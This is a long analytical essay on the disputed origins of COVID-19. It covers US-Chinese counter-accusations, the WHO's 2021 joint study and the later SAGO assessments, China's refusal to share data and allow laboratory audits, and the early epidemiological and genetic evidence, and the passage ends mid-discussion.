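The stories about laboratories began outside both governments' official statements. In late January 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, suggested a link between the virus and the high-security laboratory in Wuhan. By then a few social media users were blaming the US military. Stanford's *Virality Project (China)*, which traced the rumour across six platforms, found a Twitter post from 21 January that called the disease an American "biochemical weapon". By 1 February other users were linking the virus to the Military World Games, a sports competition for soldiers that Wuhan had hosted in October 2019. Chinese state media did not repeat these accusations at first. On 10 February the state broadcaster CGTN published a video dismissing conspiracy theories about the virus, including the lab leak.

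That changed in late February. A Japanese television report, since deleted, had suggested that COVID-19 was already in the United States in 2019. On the 23rd the Global Times, a nationalist Chinese tabloid, repeated speculation that American athletes had carried it to Wuhan. On the 25th Pompeo said that Chinese censorship had left other countries less prepared. Two days later Zhong Nanshan, the epidemiologist who had confirmed human-to-human transmission in January, said that the virus might not have originated in China, but gave no evidence. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted Zhong on 4 March while objecting to the phrase "China virus".

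On 12 March Zhao went much further. Robert Redfield, the director of the US CDC, had just told Congress that some Americans thought to have died of flu had really had COVID-19. Zhao posted a clip of the testimony on Twitter, demanded to know when the first American patient had fallen ill, and added, "It might be US army who brought the epidemic to Wuhan," as quoted by Global Voices (2020). A few hours later he shared an article from a conspiracy website. Chinese ambassadors in at least six countries, including France, Iran and Pakistan, passed on his claim.

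The next day, the State Department summoned Cui Tiankai, the Chinese ambassador. David Stilwell, its senior official for East Asia, delivered a "stern representation", and an American spokesman described Cui as "very defensive", according to the South China Morning Post's *US State Department summons Chinese Ambassador Cui Tiankai*.

On 17 March reporters asked Trump about the phrase "Chinese virus". He replied that China had falsely accused the American military, and that "rather than having an argument" it was better to name the place the virus came from. The Washington Examiner's *Trump* (2020) quotes the exchange. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper says instead that the US government coined the phrase that day to redirect public anger, a day after it had finally issued guidelines on social distancing. The white paper does not mention Zhao's posts, so readers would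 not learn from it that Trump was responding to a Chinese accusation.

Trump's explanation is also incomplete. American officials were already naming the virus after China or Wuhan before Zhao's post, and Zhao had complained about it a week before he posted. Each government could therefore say that the other had started the dispute. Redfield had asked officials to avoid such labels, but Trump and Pompeo kept using them.

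The quarrel then eased for a few weeks. Cui publicly rejected the theory that the virus came from a US military laboratory, a rare case of one senior Chinese diplomat contradicting another. On 24 March Trump agreed to stop saying "Chinese virus". But Pompeo's insistence on "Wuhan virus" kept the G7 foreign ministers from agreeing on a joint statement that week.

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 27 March, Beijing time, and Trump tweeted "Much respect!" afterwards (Leigh, 2020, *'Critical moment:' Trump and China's Xi pledge cooperation on coronavirus*). According to the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Speaks with US President Donald Trump on the Phone* (2020), Xi offered to share information "without reservation" and Trump thanked China for medical supplies. The two leaders agreed to keep a civil tone and stay in touch, but the account contains no promise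 of samples or patient records, and no agreement about where the virus came from.

On 31 March, when a Fox News interviewer asked about Chinese disinformation, Trump replied, "They do it and we do it, and we call them different things," according to The Washington Times (2020). Even Pompeo began to talk about countries working together. Cui wrote warmly about Americans in the New York Times, and the State Department welcomed the article but asked again for virus data. The Pioneer's *Suddenly, it's no longer the "Wuhan virus"* described this as a truce in which each side saw "at least a tactical interest".

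The truce was failing within three weeks. On 14 April Trump suspended American funding for the WHO, which he accused of siding with China. On 27 April he hinted that he would demand more from China than the $165 billion in damages a German newspaper had proposed for Germany. On 30 April he claimed to have seen evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 3 May Pompeo said in an interview that there was "enormous evidence" for this, according to Axios' *Pompeo says there's "enormous evidence" coronavirus originated in Wuhan lab* (2020).

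Neither of them produced the evidence. On 30 April the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, had said it was still examining both an animal source and a laboratory accident but had ruled out a man-made virus. Pompeo told the interviewer that the best experts thought the virus was man-made. When she pointed out the office's statement, he said he agreed with that too. Senior intelligence officials said privately that the case for an accident was mainly circumstantial and drew on public material, according to KFF Health News' *Pompeo Claims There Is Evidence Virus Came From Chinese Lab* (2020).

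Hua Chunying, Zhao's superior at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied on 7 and 8 May. Hua asked Pompeo to show the evidence, and then asked whether the United States would open Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland with a biological research laboratory, to international investigators. When a reporter asked if the ministry still believed Zhao's claim about the athletes, Hua answered that Zhao had only said "might", and that nobody questioned American leaders in the same way. China Daily's *Can the US open Fort Detrick, other labs for investigation?* (2020) printed the exchange.

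Stanford researchers wrote at the end of March that Chinese officials were no longer amplifying the US Army story. It returned five weeks later, just after Trump and Pompeo blamed the Wuhan laboratory, which suggests that Beijing was using it to reply and could have left it alone if the truce had held.

### Testing the US Army claim

In the full version of the story, the virus escaped from Fort Detrick in the summer of 2019, American doctors mistook the illness for vaping injuries or flu, and soldiers then carried the virus to Wuhan in October. Chinese officials rarely say all of this at once. They usually mention two or three of the events and demand an explanation.

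**Fort Detrick.** The US CDC did stop work on the most dangerous pathogens at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in July 2019. Inspectors had found problems with wastewater treatment and staff who did not follow safety procedures. The institute said that no pathogens had been found outside authorized areas, and it began to reopen that November.

Hua quoted the reason for the closure, that the laboratory had failed to "implement and maintain containment procedures", and minutes later demanded that Washington disclose it. The 2025 white paper dates the closure to July 2019 in one passage and to "late 2019", which is much closer to the outbreak, in another. Beijing has a point about secrecy, because the CDC cited national security when it withheld details of the inspection. But there is no evidence that the institute had SARS-CoV-2 or a close relative of it, or that anyone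 who worked there caught it.

The 2025 white paper lists 1,500 serious incidents in American laboratories between 2006 and 2013. Pompeo made a similar argument about Wuhan when he said that Chinese laboratories had exposed the world to viruses before (Fortune, 2020). Past accidents show only that another one is possible. Pompeo's argument is still the stronger of the two because the Wuhan institute studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began, whereas Fort Detrick is on another continent.

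In 2019 American hospitals admitted 2,807 people with severe lung damage, and 68 of them died. The white paper describes these cases as mysterious and highly similar to COVID-19. The cause was unknown in the summer, but by the end of the year researchers had found vitamin E acetate, an oil that dealers used to dilute cannabis vaping liquid, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients. The patients' median age was about 24, while COVID-19 mainly killed old people. The outbreak also peaked in September and then declined, which a new and highly contagious virus would not have done in a country taking no precautions against it.

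This counts against any version of the story in which the virus was spreading in the United States by July 2019. When it did spread there in early 2020, it filled New York's hospitals within weeks.

American soldiers did compete in the Military World Games in Wuhan, and some athletes from several countries later said they had been ill there. But they could have had colds, and nobody has produced a positive test from a member of the American team at the time. The Games ended on 27 October. A Chinese study cited in the white paper estimates that the Wuhan outbreak began between mid-November and early December. The virus could have spread unnoticed for a few weeks before that, but if it had been at the Games, soldiers would also have taken it home to more than 100 countries.

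Other evidence in the white paper contradicts the claim. Chinese scientists found no unusual clusters of respiratory illness in Wuhan between October and early December, and no antibodies in 43,850 samples from blood donors taken from September to December. The blood study is weaker than Beijing thinks, since it missed the virus in December, when the virus was certainly in the city. But Beijing cannot use the study to show that Wuhan was free of the virus in the autumn and also suggest that Americans brought the virus there in October. That may be why the 2025 paper omits the Games.

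The paper offers several other signs of early infection in the United States:

| Evidence Beijing cites | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 19 respiratory outbreaks in Virginia from May to October 2019, against 13 and 15 in the two previous years | A small rise, and no wider epidemic followed |
| 41 percent more flu admissions in South Carolina in the first week of December 2019 than a year before | Flu seasons start earlier in some years |
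| 171 early patients in Florida | The earliest date from January 2020, after the outbreak in Wuhan |
| Antibodies in 106 of 7,389 blood samples from nine states, 13 December to 17 January | A test with a 1 percent error rate would give about 74 false positives |
| Antibodies in 9 of 24,079 samples, 2 January to 18 March 2020 | The earliest, from 7 January, fits infection by a traveller in December |
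| One positive result among 241 deer sampled before 2020 | A single result may be an error |
| 28 incidents at a North Carolina university, six of them with altered coronaviruses | Beijing connects none of them to SARS-CoV-2 |

Some of the 106 blood samples may be true positives, in which case the virus reached the United States several weeks before doctors noticed it. But people in Wuhan were probably catching it by late November, so positive samples from mid-December would be evidence that travelers brought the virus to the United States early, not that it originated there.

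Hua's use of the Florida patients shows how loosely officials handled this material. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2020* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020), Hua first dates the 171 cases to November 2019 and later, in the same answer, to January. Only the November date would have supported the argument.

### Frozen food

Beijing's other theory accuses no army. It holds that imported frozen food carried the virus into the Huanan market.

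Some evidence supports this. In September 2020 two dockworkers in Qingdao tested positive after unloading frozen food, and Chinese scientists grew live virus from the packaging. That summer, outbreaks had begun among seafood workers in Beijing, after 56 days without a new case, and in Dalian, after 111. Chinese investigators blamed imports for both.

The Qingdao case is good evidence that the virus can survive on a frozen package, but weaker evidence that the package infected the workers, because a genetic match between the two does not show which contaminated the other. The bigger problem is that in November 2019 there was no known outbreak abroad from which contaminated food could have come, whereas by mid-2020 infected people were packing food all over the world. An exporter would probably also have shipped to other cities as well as to Wuhan.

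The 2021 joint study called the frozen-food route "possible" and rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". The State Council Information Office reproduces both ratings in the 2025 white paper, then says that scientists have ruled out Wuhan as the natural origin, though the study did not say that.

### The campaign of 2021

The American accusations became more respectable under President Joe Biden, who in May 2021 ordered the intelligence agencies to review the virus's origin within 90 days. Zhao responded by asking what secrets the United States was hiding at Fort Detrick and in more than 200 laboratories abroad. That summer China wrote to the WHO that if investigators still could not rule out a lab leak, they should in fairness also look at Fort Detrick and the University of North Carolina. An online petition demanding an inquiry at the base accompanied the letter.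 Chinese state media said it had 25 million signatures.

The campaign also included an invented scientist. On 24 July 2021 someone opened a Facebook account in the name of Wilson Edwards, supposedly a Swiss biologist, and wrote that the United States was pressing WHO scientists to blame China. Chinese state newspapers and broadcasters quoted Edwards as an independent expert. In August the Swiss embassy in Beijing said it could find no Swiss citizen of that name and no academic work by one, and asked the Chinese media to correct their stories. Several deleted the articles.

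In December Meta said it had removed more than 500 Facebook accounts that helped spread the post. It traced the network to people in China, including employees of a private security company in Sichuan, and to employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in other countries. These findings do not establish who ordered the operation. Meta found that the operation attracted almost no genuine interest from the English-speaking users it was aimed at, so most of its audience was probably Chinese people who read about a foreign expert in Chinese newspapers.

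### What a counter-accusation achieves

To make a *counter-accusation* is to respond to an accusation by claiming that the accuser is the real source, as when a driver blamed for a crash blames the other driver. Beijing's counter-accusation, the Fort Detrick story, persuaded few foreign governments. Beijing still maintained it for five years, which makes more sense if persuading them was not the main purpose.

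The army story was more useful to Beijing at home than abroad, where Beijing had better material. CNA (2020), an American research organisation, describes how China contrasted the poor US response with its own success to lower trust in Washington. At home, people had been furious about the treatment of the doctor Li Wenliang. Olivia Cheung of the SOAS China Institute in London told The Cairo Review that presenting the pandemic as a contest with the United States helped repair the Communist Party's legitimacy and Xi's authority.

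It is hard to say how many Chinese people believe the story. CGTN announced in 2021 that 96.5 percent of respondents to its poll on Weibo, a Chinese social network, wanted an investigation in the United States. But the respondents were self-selected users of a censored platform, and CGTN did not ask them what they believed. One Chinese scholar guessed privately that 90 percent of people in villages and small cities thought the virus was American. A 2021 survey of more than 2,000 Chinese people found that 75 percent had a negative opinion of the United States, but that does not show how many blamed it for the pandemic.

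American opinion is better documented. The Pew Research Center surveyed 8,914 adults in mid-March 2020, before Trump endorsed the laboratory theory, and 29 percent thought that someone had made the virus in a laboratory. In Economist/YouGov polls, which usually question about 1,500 people, the share who thought the virus came from a Chinese laboratory rose from 54 percent in May 2020 to 66 percent in early 2023, when 53 percent of Democrats thought so. Both governments' stories had a large audience that was ready to believe the worst of the other country, though the stories are not equally plausible.

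A counter-accusation also burdens the accuser. After Zhao's posts, American officials had to spend time defending their own soldiers. Trump's remark that "they do it and we do it" helped Beijing a little, because it equated a charge of real secrecy with an invented story about athletes. But the tactic also hurts the side that uses it. Zhao's posts gave Trump a reason to say "Chinese virus" more often, and China's own ambassador had to disown them.

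The claim helps Beijing most when it faces calls for an investigation. A country that is the only suspect looks guilty if it refuses to admit inspectors, but once another country is also under suspicion, it can offer to open its laboratories when the other does. The offer was safe for Beijing because the United States was never likely to let foreign inspectors into a military biodefence laboratory because of a rumour. By 2025 China's National Health Commission had stopped asking for equal treatment and said that the next phase of the search should take place "mainly in the US".

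## What the international investigators asked for and were refused

Nobody can look for the origin of COVID-19 inside China without the Chinese government's permission, so the WHO's investigators had to negotiate what they would study, who would go and what they would see. China agreed to a good deal of research on animals, markets and hospital statistics. It refused to share the individual records of the first patients or to let outsiders audit laboratories in Wuhan, so the investigators could search properly only for origins that China was willing to let them find.

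### How China and the WHO designed the study

In May 2020, a few weeks after Australia called for an independent inquiry, the WHO's member states asked its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from. Their resolution was worded as if the virus had spread naturally from animals to people, and it did not mention laboratories.

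That summer the WHO sent an advance team to China to agree terms. The resulting document, dated 31 July and published by WHO (2020) in November, divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would review hospital records and death registers in Wuhan, interview early patients, test stored blood and map what the Huanan market had sold. The second would follow up any leads, in China or elsewhere. The terms ruled out no hypothesis, but none of the listed studies would have examined a laboratory. The closest was a suggestion to test stored blood from people at higher risk, such as laboratory workers.

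The terms also required both sides to agree on the team, which gave China a say in who came. Chinese researchers would start the first-phase studies, and the foreign researchers would build on that work instead of repeating it. The document included a warning that an epidemic may not have started where doctors first detect it, which is true but was also convenient for Beijing.

According to the joint team's report (WHO, 2021), the WHO sent China a list of ten outside scientists on 30 September 2020, and China said two weeks later that it had no objection. The ten came from ten countries, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Australia. Seven people from the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined them, so the international and Chinese sides each had 17 members. Peter Ben Embarek, a Danish food-safety specialist at the WHO, co-led the team with Liang Wannian, who headed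 the Chinese health commission's COVID-19 expert panel.

Peter Daszak, the American member, was an awkward choice because he ran a New York non-profit that had passed US research grants to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the places under suspicion. The WHO reviewed all the members' declared interests and found that none interfered with the work.

Few governments would let foreigners move freely through their hospitals, and even one with nothing to hide would probably have asked for most of these conditions. The same conditions would also have protected a government that was hiding something.

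### Four weeks in Wuhan

The visit lasted from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international members spent the first two weeks in quarantine, talking to their Chinese colleagues by video. The two sides then worked together in person for only 14 days, and Chinese health rules required the team to arrange every visit and interview in advance. They saw hospitals, two markets, several disease-control centres and an exhibition about COVID-19. They went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology once, on 3 February. In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021), Thea Fischer, a Danish epidemiologist on the team, stressed how little time they had had.

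Chinese teams had finished or begun most of the research before the international investigators arrived. Staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan had gone through 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They identified 92 patients who might have had COVID-19, then ruled them all out after tests and a further review. Other Chinese teams had tested more than 80,000 samples from animals in 31 provinces and found no trace of the virus.

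The joint study did produce new evidence. The Chinese count of confirmed patients who fell ill in December 2019 rose from 124 in July 2020 to 174 by the time of the visit. Chinese researchers had also traced the Huanan market's wild-animal sellers back to their suppliers. Some of these suppliers were farms in provinces where bats carry related viruses. Ben Embarek and Daszak both found this exciting.

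But the foreign members could check little of this themselves. For example, a table of totals would not have shown whether the doctors who rejected the 92 patients had used too strict a test.

### The patient records

Dominic Dwyer, an Australian infectious disease specialist on the team, spoke to Reuters soon after leaving Wuhan. The Inquirer's *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data on early COVID* (2021) reports that he said the team had asked for raw data on the 174 patients and received only a summary. The team wanted "line listings", which record the investigators' questions to each patient, the patient's answers and how the investigators interpreted them. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, reported that the team kept asking for the listings and that Dwyer could only speculate about why China did not provide them.

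Ben Embarek was more forgiving. He said that privacy laws stop personal data from leaving China, as they do in most countries, and that compiling records from hundreds of clinics takes time. His explanation is reasonable for the 76,253 records but much less convincing for the data on 174 patients, because an official could have deleted their names in an afternoon.

Soon after the report came out, the Chinese members held their own briefing, which the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) presents as an account of "key consensuses". Liang disputed the complaint, telling reporters that both sides had seen the same data in Wuhan, although Chinese law prevented the foreigners from copying or photographing some of it. Dwyer is more likely to be right about the raw records, since Ben Embarek also said that the team had trouble getting them.

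One patient's case shows why the records mattered. Dwyer wrote in The Tyee (2021) that the team had met the first confirmed case, a man who fell ill on 8 December 2019. This was the accountant who, as later emerged, did not develop COVID-19 until 16 December. The investigators got the date wrong despite meeting him, and his medical records might have corrected the error. Because he had no link to the Huanan market, treating him as the first patient made the market look less likely to be the source.

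### Four hypotheses and how the team rated them

The team rated each possible route on a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely".

| Route into people | Rating | Main argument for | Main argument against | New studies proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | Decades of evolution separate the known bat viruses from SARS-CoV-2, which suggests a missing step | Chinese teams found no infected animal | Yes |
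| Directly from a bat or other original host | Possible to likely | Bats carry related viruses | People rarely come into contact with bats | Yes |
| On frozen food | Possible | Scientists found live virus on packaging in 2020 | The virus was not circulating widely in 2019 | Yes |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | Accidents happen, and the Wuhan institute had sequenced the closest known relative | The laboratories had no record of the virus and reported no infected staff | No |

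The team did not consider deliberate release, and it relied on other scientists' work to dismiss deliberate engineering.

The top rating is defensible even without an infected animal, because earlier coronaviruses had reached people through animals and finding the right one can take years. The gap between the ratings for frozen food and a laboratory incident is harder to defend. WHO rates the frozen food route "possible", although it describes the chance that the original host contaminated frozen food as "very low" and infection from imported food in 2019 as "extraordinary". It rates a laboratory incident two steps lower, despite saying that laboratory accidents are rare but do happen, and that a disease-control laboratory in Wuhan moved to a site near the market on 2 December 2019.

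Most of the evidence against a laboratory incident came from the laboratories themselves. Dwyer was satisfied with their safety procedures and with negative antibody tests on their staff, but said that a true forensic examination was "not what we are there to do". Ben Embarek agreed that the team had not carried out a full audit, but at the end of the visit he had told reporters in Wuhan that the laboratory theory needed no further study, according to Fortune's *The WHO rejects lab theory as it searches for the origin* (2021). When the team's report appeared, *Health Policy Watch*, a news site in Geneva, wrote that the team had dismissed the theory too quickly.

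### How the team settled the laboratory wording

At the briefing on 30 March, a reporter asked how 34 people had agreed on the ratings. Ben Embarek said they had argued until they reached a consensus, and that the report would have included competing views if they had failed. He acknowledged political pressure from all sides, including from outside China, but said nobody had pressed the team to remove anything critical.

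Ben Embarek gave a less tidy account to TV2, a Danish broadcaster, in a documentary shown that August. The Chinese members had resisted any mention of the laboratory hypothesis in the report, according to the South China Morning Post's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe after China mission leader cites*. He said the argument lasted until 48 hours before the end of the mission, when his Chinese counterpart agreed to let the report discuss the hypothesis on condition that it recommended no specific studies of it.

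The published text fits that account. It proposes new research on the other three routes, but its only suggestions on laboratories are routine internal reviews at high-security ones worldwide and follow-up of any new evidence.

Ben Embarek also told TV2 it was a "probable hypothesis" that a researcher had caught the virus while collecting bat samples, and that the disease-control laboratory near the market deserved a closer look. The WHO replied that this was nothing new, because he had given the interviews in March and April. Those dates make the WHO look worse, because they mean he was describing a bargain to a television crew at about the time he was telling the press that scientific argument had produced the rating.

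The international investigators got the lab-leak hypothesis into the report, but in exchange they gave up the follow-up studies. Such bargaining is common when a large committee has to agree on a text. Within months, Beijing was citing the "extremely unlikely" rating that the investigators had agreed to.

### The second phase

On the day the report came out, Tedros said the team had struggled to get raw data and that its assessment of a laboratory incident was not "extensive enough". He offered to send further missions with specialists, according to UN News (2021). He also said the team would need access to biological samples going back to at least September 2019.

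The United States and 13 other governments issued a joint statement the same day, available in the UK government's *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*. They said that the study had started late and "lacked access to complete, original data and samples", but did not say who was responsible or mention laboratories. They endorsed the recommended animal studies and asked for a second phase. China's foreign ministry replied that it had been open, and that politicising the issue would "severely hinder global cooperation", according to the German broadcaster DW.

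Daszak was still optimistic. He told the March briefing that China had agreed to follow the recommendations, and he expected much more information to come out.

On 15 July Tedros said that missing raw data from the first days of the outbreak was holding up the search for the virus's origin, as Interaksyon's *China should provide raw data on pandemic’s origins* (2021) reported. The next day he proposed five kinds of work for the second phase. Four dealt mainly with animals, markets and the earliest cases. The fifth was "audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions" in the area of the first known cases, according to the text of the speech published by American Rhetoric (2021). China and several other countries had just written that the search must stay free of politics. Tedros agreed, and said that for this to happen he expected China to share all relevant data.

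China rejected the plan on 22 July. Its deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, called it disrespectful to common sense and arrogant towards science, and objected that it prioritised research into a breach of laboratory rules in China. According to GZERO Media, an American commentary site, Beijing's main reason was that the Chinese authorities had already ruled the laboratories out. In August Beijing added that no more research was necessary because the first study had found a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", ScandAsia reported in *Following interview with Danish researcher*.

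These are weak reasons. China could not expect others to accept its investigation of its own laboratories, since the point of an audit was to check that investigation. The first study could not show that an audit was unnecessary, because its authors said they had not done one and had promised not to propose one. Beijing had better grounds for its complaint about politics, because President Biden had ordered his intelligence review in May. But it could still have accepted the work on animals and early patients while refusing the audits.

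The WHO tried to make the request sound less like an accusation. It said in August that better safety was important in all laboratories, "including in China", according to Fox News (2021). The foreign members of the team warned in *Nature* that month that time was running out, partly because antibodies in early patients would fade. Chinese state media treated the matter as closed. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), a Xinhua chronology from September, says the joint team had "completed the China part" of the search. Some research continued under Chinese control. The foreign members had hoped to help study stored samples from Wuhan's blood donors, but Chinese scientists did that work alone.

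### SAGO starts again

With the second phase blocked, the WHO set up a permanent body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO (2021) gave it a mandate to independently evaluate all available findings on SARS-CoV-2 and advise on further studies. Its 27 members came from different countries, including China. Unlike the joint team, SAGO did not need a Chinese co-leader to approve the wording of its conclusions. But it could only evaluate what others had published or chose to send, so China still controlled the evidence.

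Tedros wrote twice to senior Chinese officials in February 2022 to ask for information, including details of the earliest cases. SAGO's preliminary report in June said that "key pieces of data" were still missing, and that the possibility of a laboratory accident needed study because such accidents had started outbreaks before. Al Jazeera's *COVID origins* called this a sharp reversal of the WHO's position the year before.

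Three members, from China, Russia and Brazil, objected to the call for laboratory studies, saying there was no new evidence to challenge the joint study's conclusion. The Russian member, Vladimir Dedkov, had been on the joint team. Their objection would have been stronger if the joint study had investigated the laboratories thoroughly.

### The market sequences that appeared and vanished

In late January 2023, scientists at China CDC uploaded genetic sequence files to GISAID, the international database that had received China's first official genomes. The files came from swabs that Chinese teams had taken at the Huanan market three years earlier. Nobody announced the upload, and Florence Débarre, the French evolutionary biologist who later re-examined Bloom's recovered sequences, came across the files on 4 March.

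Débarre and colleagues in several countries downloaded the files and found genetic material from wild animals in swabs that had also tested positive for the virus. How much this reveals about the virus's origin is a separate question. The researchers contacted the Chinese scientists to suggest working together, and soon afterwards the files were no longer public.

The WHO learned of the data on 12 March and asked China CDC to share it. SAGO met two days later to hear from the Chinese and international researchers. On 17 March, Tedros told reporters that China could and should have shared the data three years earlier (WHO, 2023). Michael Ryan of the WHO compared the files to one piece of a jigsaw, important but not enough to show the whole picture (UN News, 2023). The Chinese team published its paper in *Nature* in early April and released the data again.

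GISAID explained the withdrawal by saying that the submitters were updating their records for a paper under review. Scientists often keep data private until they publish, so the withdrawal could be innocent, but this explains only a few weeks of secrecy. The joint team knew in 2021 that 73 of 923 swabs from the market had tested positive, and it suggested using DNA to identify the animals there. China CDC already had files that could have helped, and its scientists described the swabs in a draft paper in February 2022 without releasing the files.

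Outsiders learned more about the animals in the market from an unannounced upload than from a four-week visit that China had agreed to. Cyprus Mail's *China holds the key to understanding COVID origins* (2023) reports that Tedros was still asking for the rest of the data in April 2023, and that he said nobody could settle the question of origin without seeing everything China had.

### The 2025 report and the dissent

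SAGO finished its work on 27 June 2025 with a 78-page report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025). It concluded that most of the published evidence supports spillover, but that nobody can yet say when, where or how the virus entered people. According to Global News, the virus's closest known relatives, from bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that SAGO could not rule out a laboratory accident.

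Tedros summed this up by saying that all hypotheses must stay on the table. SAGO kept the laboratory hypothesis open because it lacked the evidence needed to test it. It did not find all the hypotheses equally likely, although people often take Tedros's statement to mean that the WHO considers them so.

China had been asked for three main things and had not provided them:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
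- more detailed information on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- information on the work done at laboratories in Wuhan and on their safety conditions

Marietjie Venter, the South African virologist who chaired the group, said that one member had resigned that week and that three others had asked to have their names removed from the report. Tedros nonetheless thanked all 27 members.

Three days later, China's National Health Commission said that SAGO had found no new evidence and reached no conclusion contrary to the joint study, and it blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals" for the parts it rejected, according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). Both groups did favour an animal source, but the joint study rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", while SAGO said it did not have enough information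 to exclude one.

Other critics thought SAGO had achieved too little. The news agency IPS (2025) quoted a complaint that SAGO's report added "almost nothing" to what a few independent investigators had already found.

In a later commentary in *Nature*, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members repeated the conclusion. They wrote that no one could be certain how the virus reached people until their requests were met or more data became available.

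### Refusals before and after the accusations

Beijing says that accusations wrecked the search. The order of events supports this only in part.

| What China withheld | When | What American leaders had said by then |
|---|---|---|
| The genome and detailed patient data | January 2020 | Trump was praising China's response |
| Virus samples requested by the Texas scientist James Le Duc | Late January 2020 | One senator had linked the virus to a Wuhan laboratory |
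| Most sequence files from the market swabs | From early 2020 to 2023 | Trump and Pompeo blamed a Wuhan laboratory from April 2020 |
| Individual records of the 174 patients | Early 2021 | The laboratory accusation was nine months old |
| Support for specific laboratory studies | February 2021 | The same |
| The second phase, including audits | July 2021 | Biden had ordered an intelligence review |
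| Early sequences, market details and laboratory information requested by SAGO | 2022 to 2025 | American agencies and politicians continued to accuse or suspect a laboratory |

The secrecy began in January 2020, before the accusations, and China's refusal to share the patient records in 2021 looks like a continuation of it.

The accusations also did not stop China from cooperating later. It agreed to the joint study in July 2020, less than three months after Trump and Pompeo had blamed the Wuhan institute, and it let the team in the following January. By July 2021 the accusations had grown louder, but the WHO was also making a new request, to audit the laboratories. In February 2021, before the 14 governments issued their statement and Biden ordered his review, the Chinese members had already resisted even discussing a laboratory incident.

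Beijing might have tolerated an audit if no one in Washington had already announced what it would find. The accusations probably made Beijing more determined to refuse laboratory audits, and they may explain why it also rejected the animal studies. But they are a poor explanation for the missing patient records and market data.

The refusals are also weak evidence about the origin. A government would keep auditors out if its laboratory had leaked the virus. It might also do so if its laboratories had not caused the pandemic but had other safety lapses or military work to hide, or if it expected American lawyers to use whatever the auditors found. The WHO had a milder problem getting information from China's accusers. In June 2025 Tedros said that the WHO had also asked for access to other governments' intelligence reports on the origin of the virus, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO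 chief says all hypotheses on Covid-19 origins ‘remain on the table’* (2025).

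## What the evidence says about the origin

Nobody has found an animal that carried SARS-CoV-2 before the outbreak, or a laboratory that held the virus then. Either discovery would nearly settle the dispute. Without one, people have had to rely on where early patients lived, small differences between genomes, swabs taken from the Huanan market after it was emptied, and a rejected grant application. On balance, this evidence favours spillover at the market, which SAGO also leaned towards, but a laboratory accident remains plausible. There is no comparable evidence for Beijing's claim about the US Army.

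### The first patients lived near the market

Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Arizona, and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. In *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, they report that these patients lived a median of 4.3 kilometres from the market, compared with about 16 kilometres for the city's population. In January and February, cases were spread across Wuhan, mostly in densely populated areas.

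The 120 patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it (4.0 kilometres) than the 35 with a link (5.7 kilometres). According to Worobey, stallholders caught the virus at work and went home to other districts, while the unlinked patients caught it in the streets around the market.

The main objection is that doctors may have found more patients near the market because they were looking there. By the end of December officials suspected the market, and nearby hospitals had more reason to test people with pneumonia. Michael Weissman, a physicist, argued in 2024 that this bias explains the odd distances. If market workers had passed the virus on to the patients with no known link to the market, those patients should have lived at least as far from it as the workers did. They lived closer, so perhaps doctors noticed them because of their addresses.

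Worobey and colleagues reply that doctors at several hospitals independently diagnosed the first patients from their symptoms, before anyone had identified the market as a common factor. They also found that after they excluded the 98 patients living nearest to the market, the rest still lived unusually close to it, though a stricter test, of whether the cases centred on the market, failed after they excluded 38. The best reply is that deaths from pneumonia rose first in the districts around the market. A count of those deaths does not depend on anyone suspecting COVID-19. Biased searching probably exaggerated the cluster but is unlikely to have created it.

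Even a perfect map of early cases would only show where the virus spread early. An infected person could have brought it to the market, where crowding could have helped it spread. Worobey's team doubts this because Huanan was not especially busy. At least 70 other markets in Wuhan had more social media check-ins, as did 430 other places where an outbreak might easily have started. The check-ins date from 2013 and 2014 and are a poor measure of how long people stood close together indoors, so this evidence is suggestive at most. But even if the virus came from somewhere else, its first known cluster appeared at one of only four markets in the city that regularly sold live wild mammals.

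Some advocates of a market origin overstate the case. About two thirds of the known December patients had no established link to the market, yet Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, said that the genetic data "maps all initial cases to that market" (NPR, *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes*, 2026). At the other extreme, *Was Wuhan the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), by a large group mostly at Chinese institutions, questions whether the pandemic's early centre was in Wuhan at all.

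### Two early lineages

The earliest genomes fall into two lineages, A and B, which differ at two positions out of about 30,000. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued in 2022 that the virus had jumped from animals to people at least twice, with each lineage coming from a separate jump. In their simulations, epidemics that began with a single infected person rarely produced two large branches separated by two mutations, with no surviving intermediate.

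If the virus jumped to humans twice, a lab leak becomes much harder to believe. A stall of infected animals could easily infect two customers, but a laboratory would have had to infect people twice within a few weeks, and both lineages would have had to turn up at the same market.

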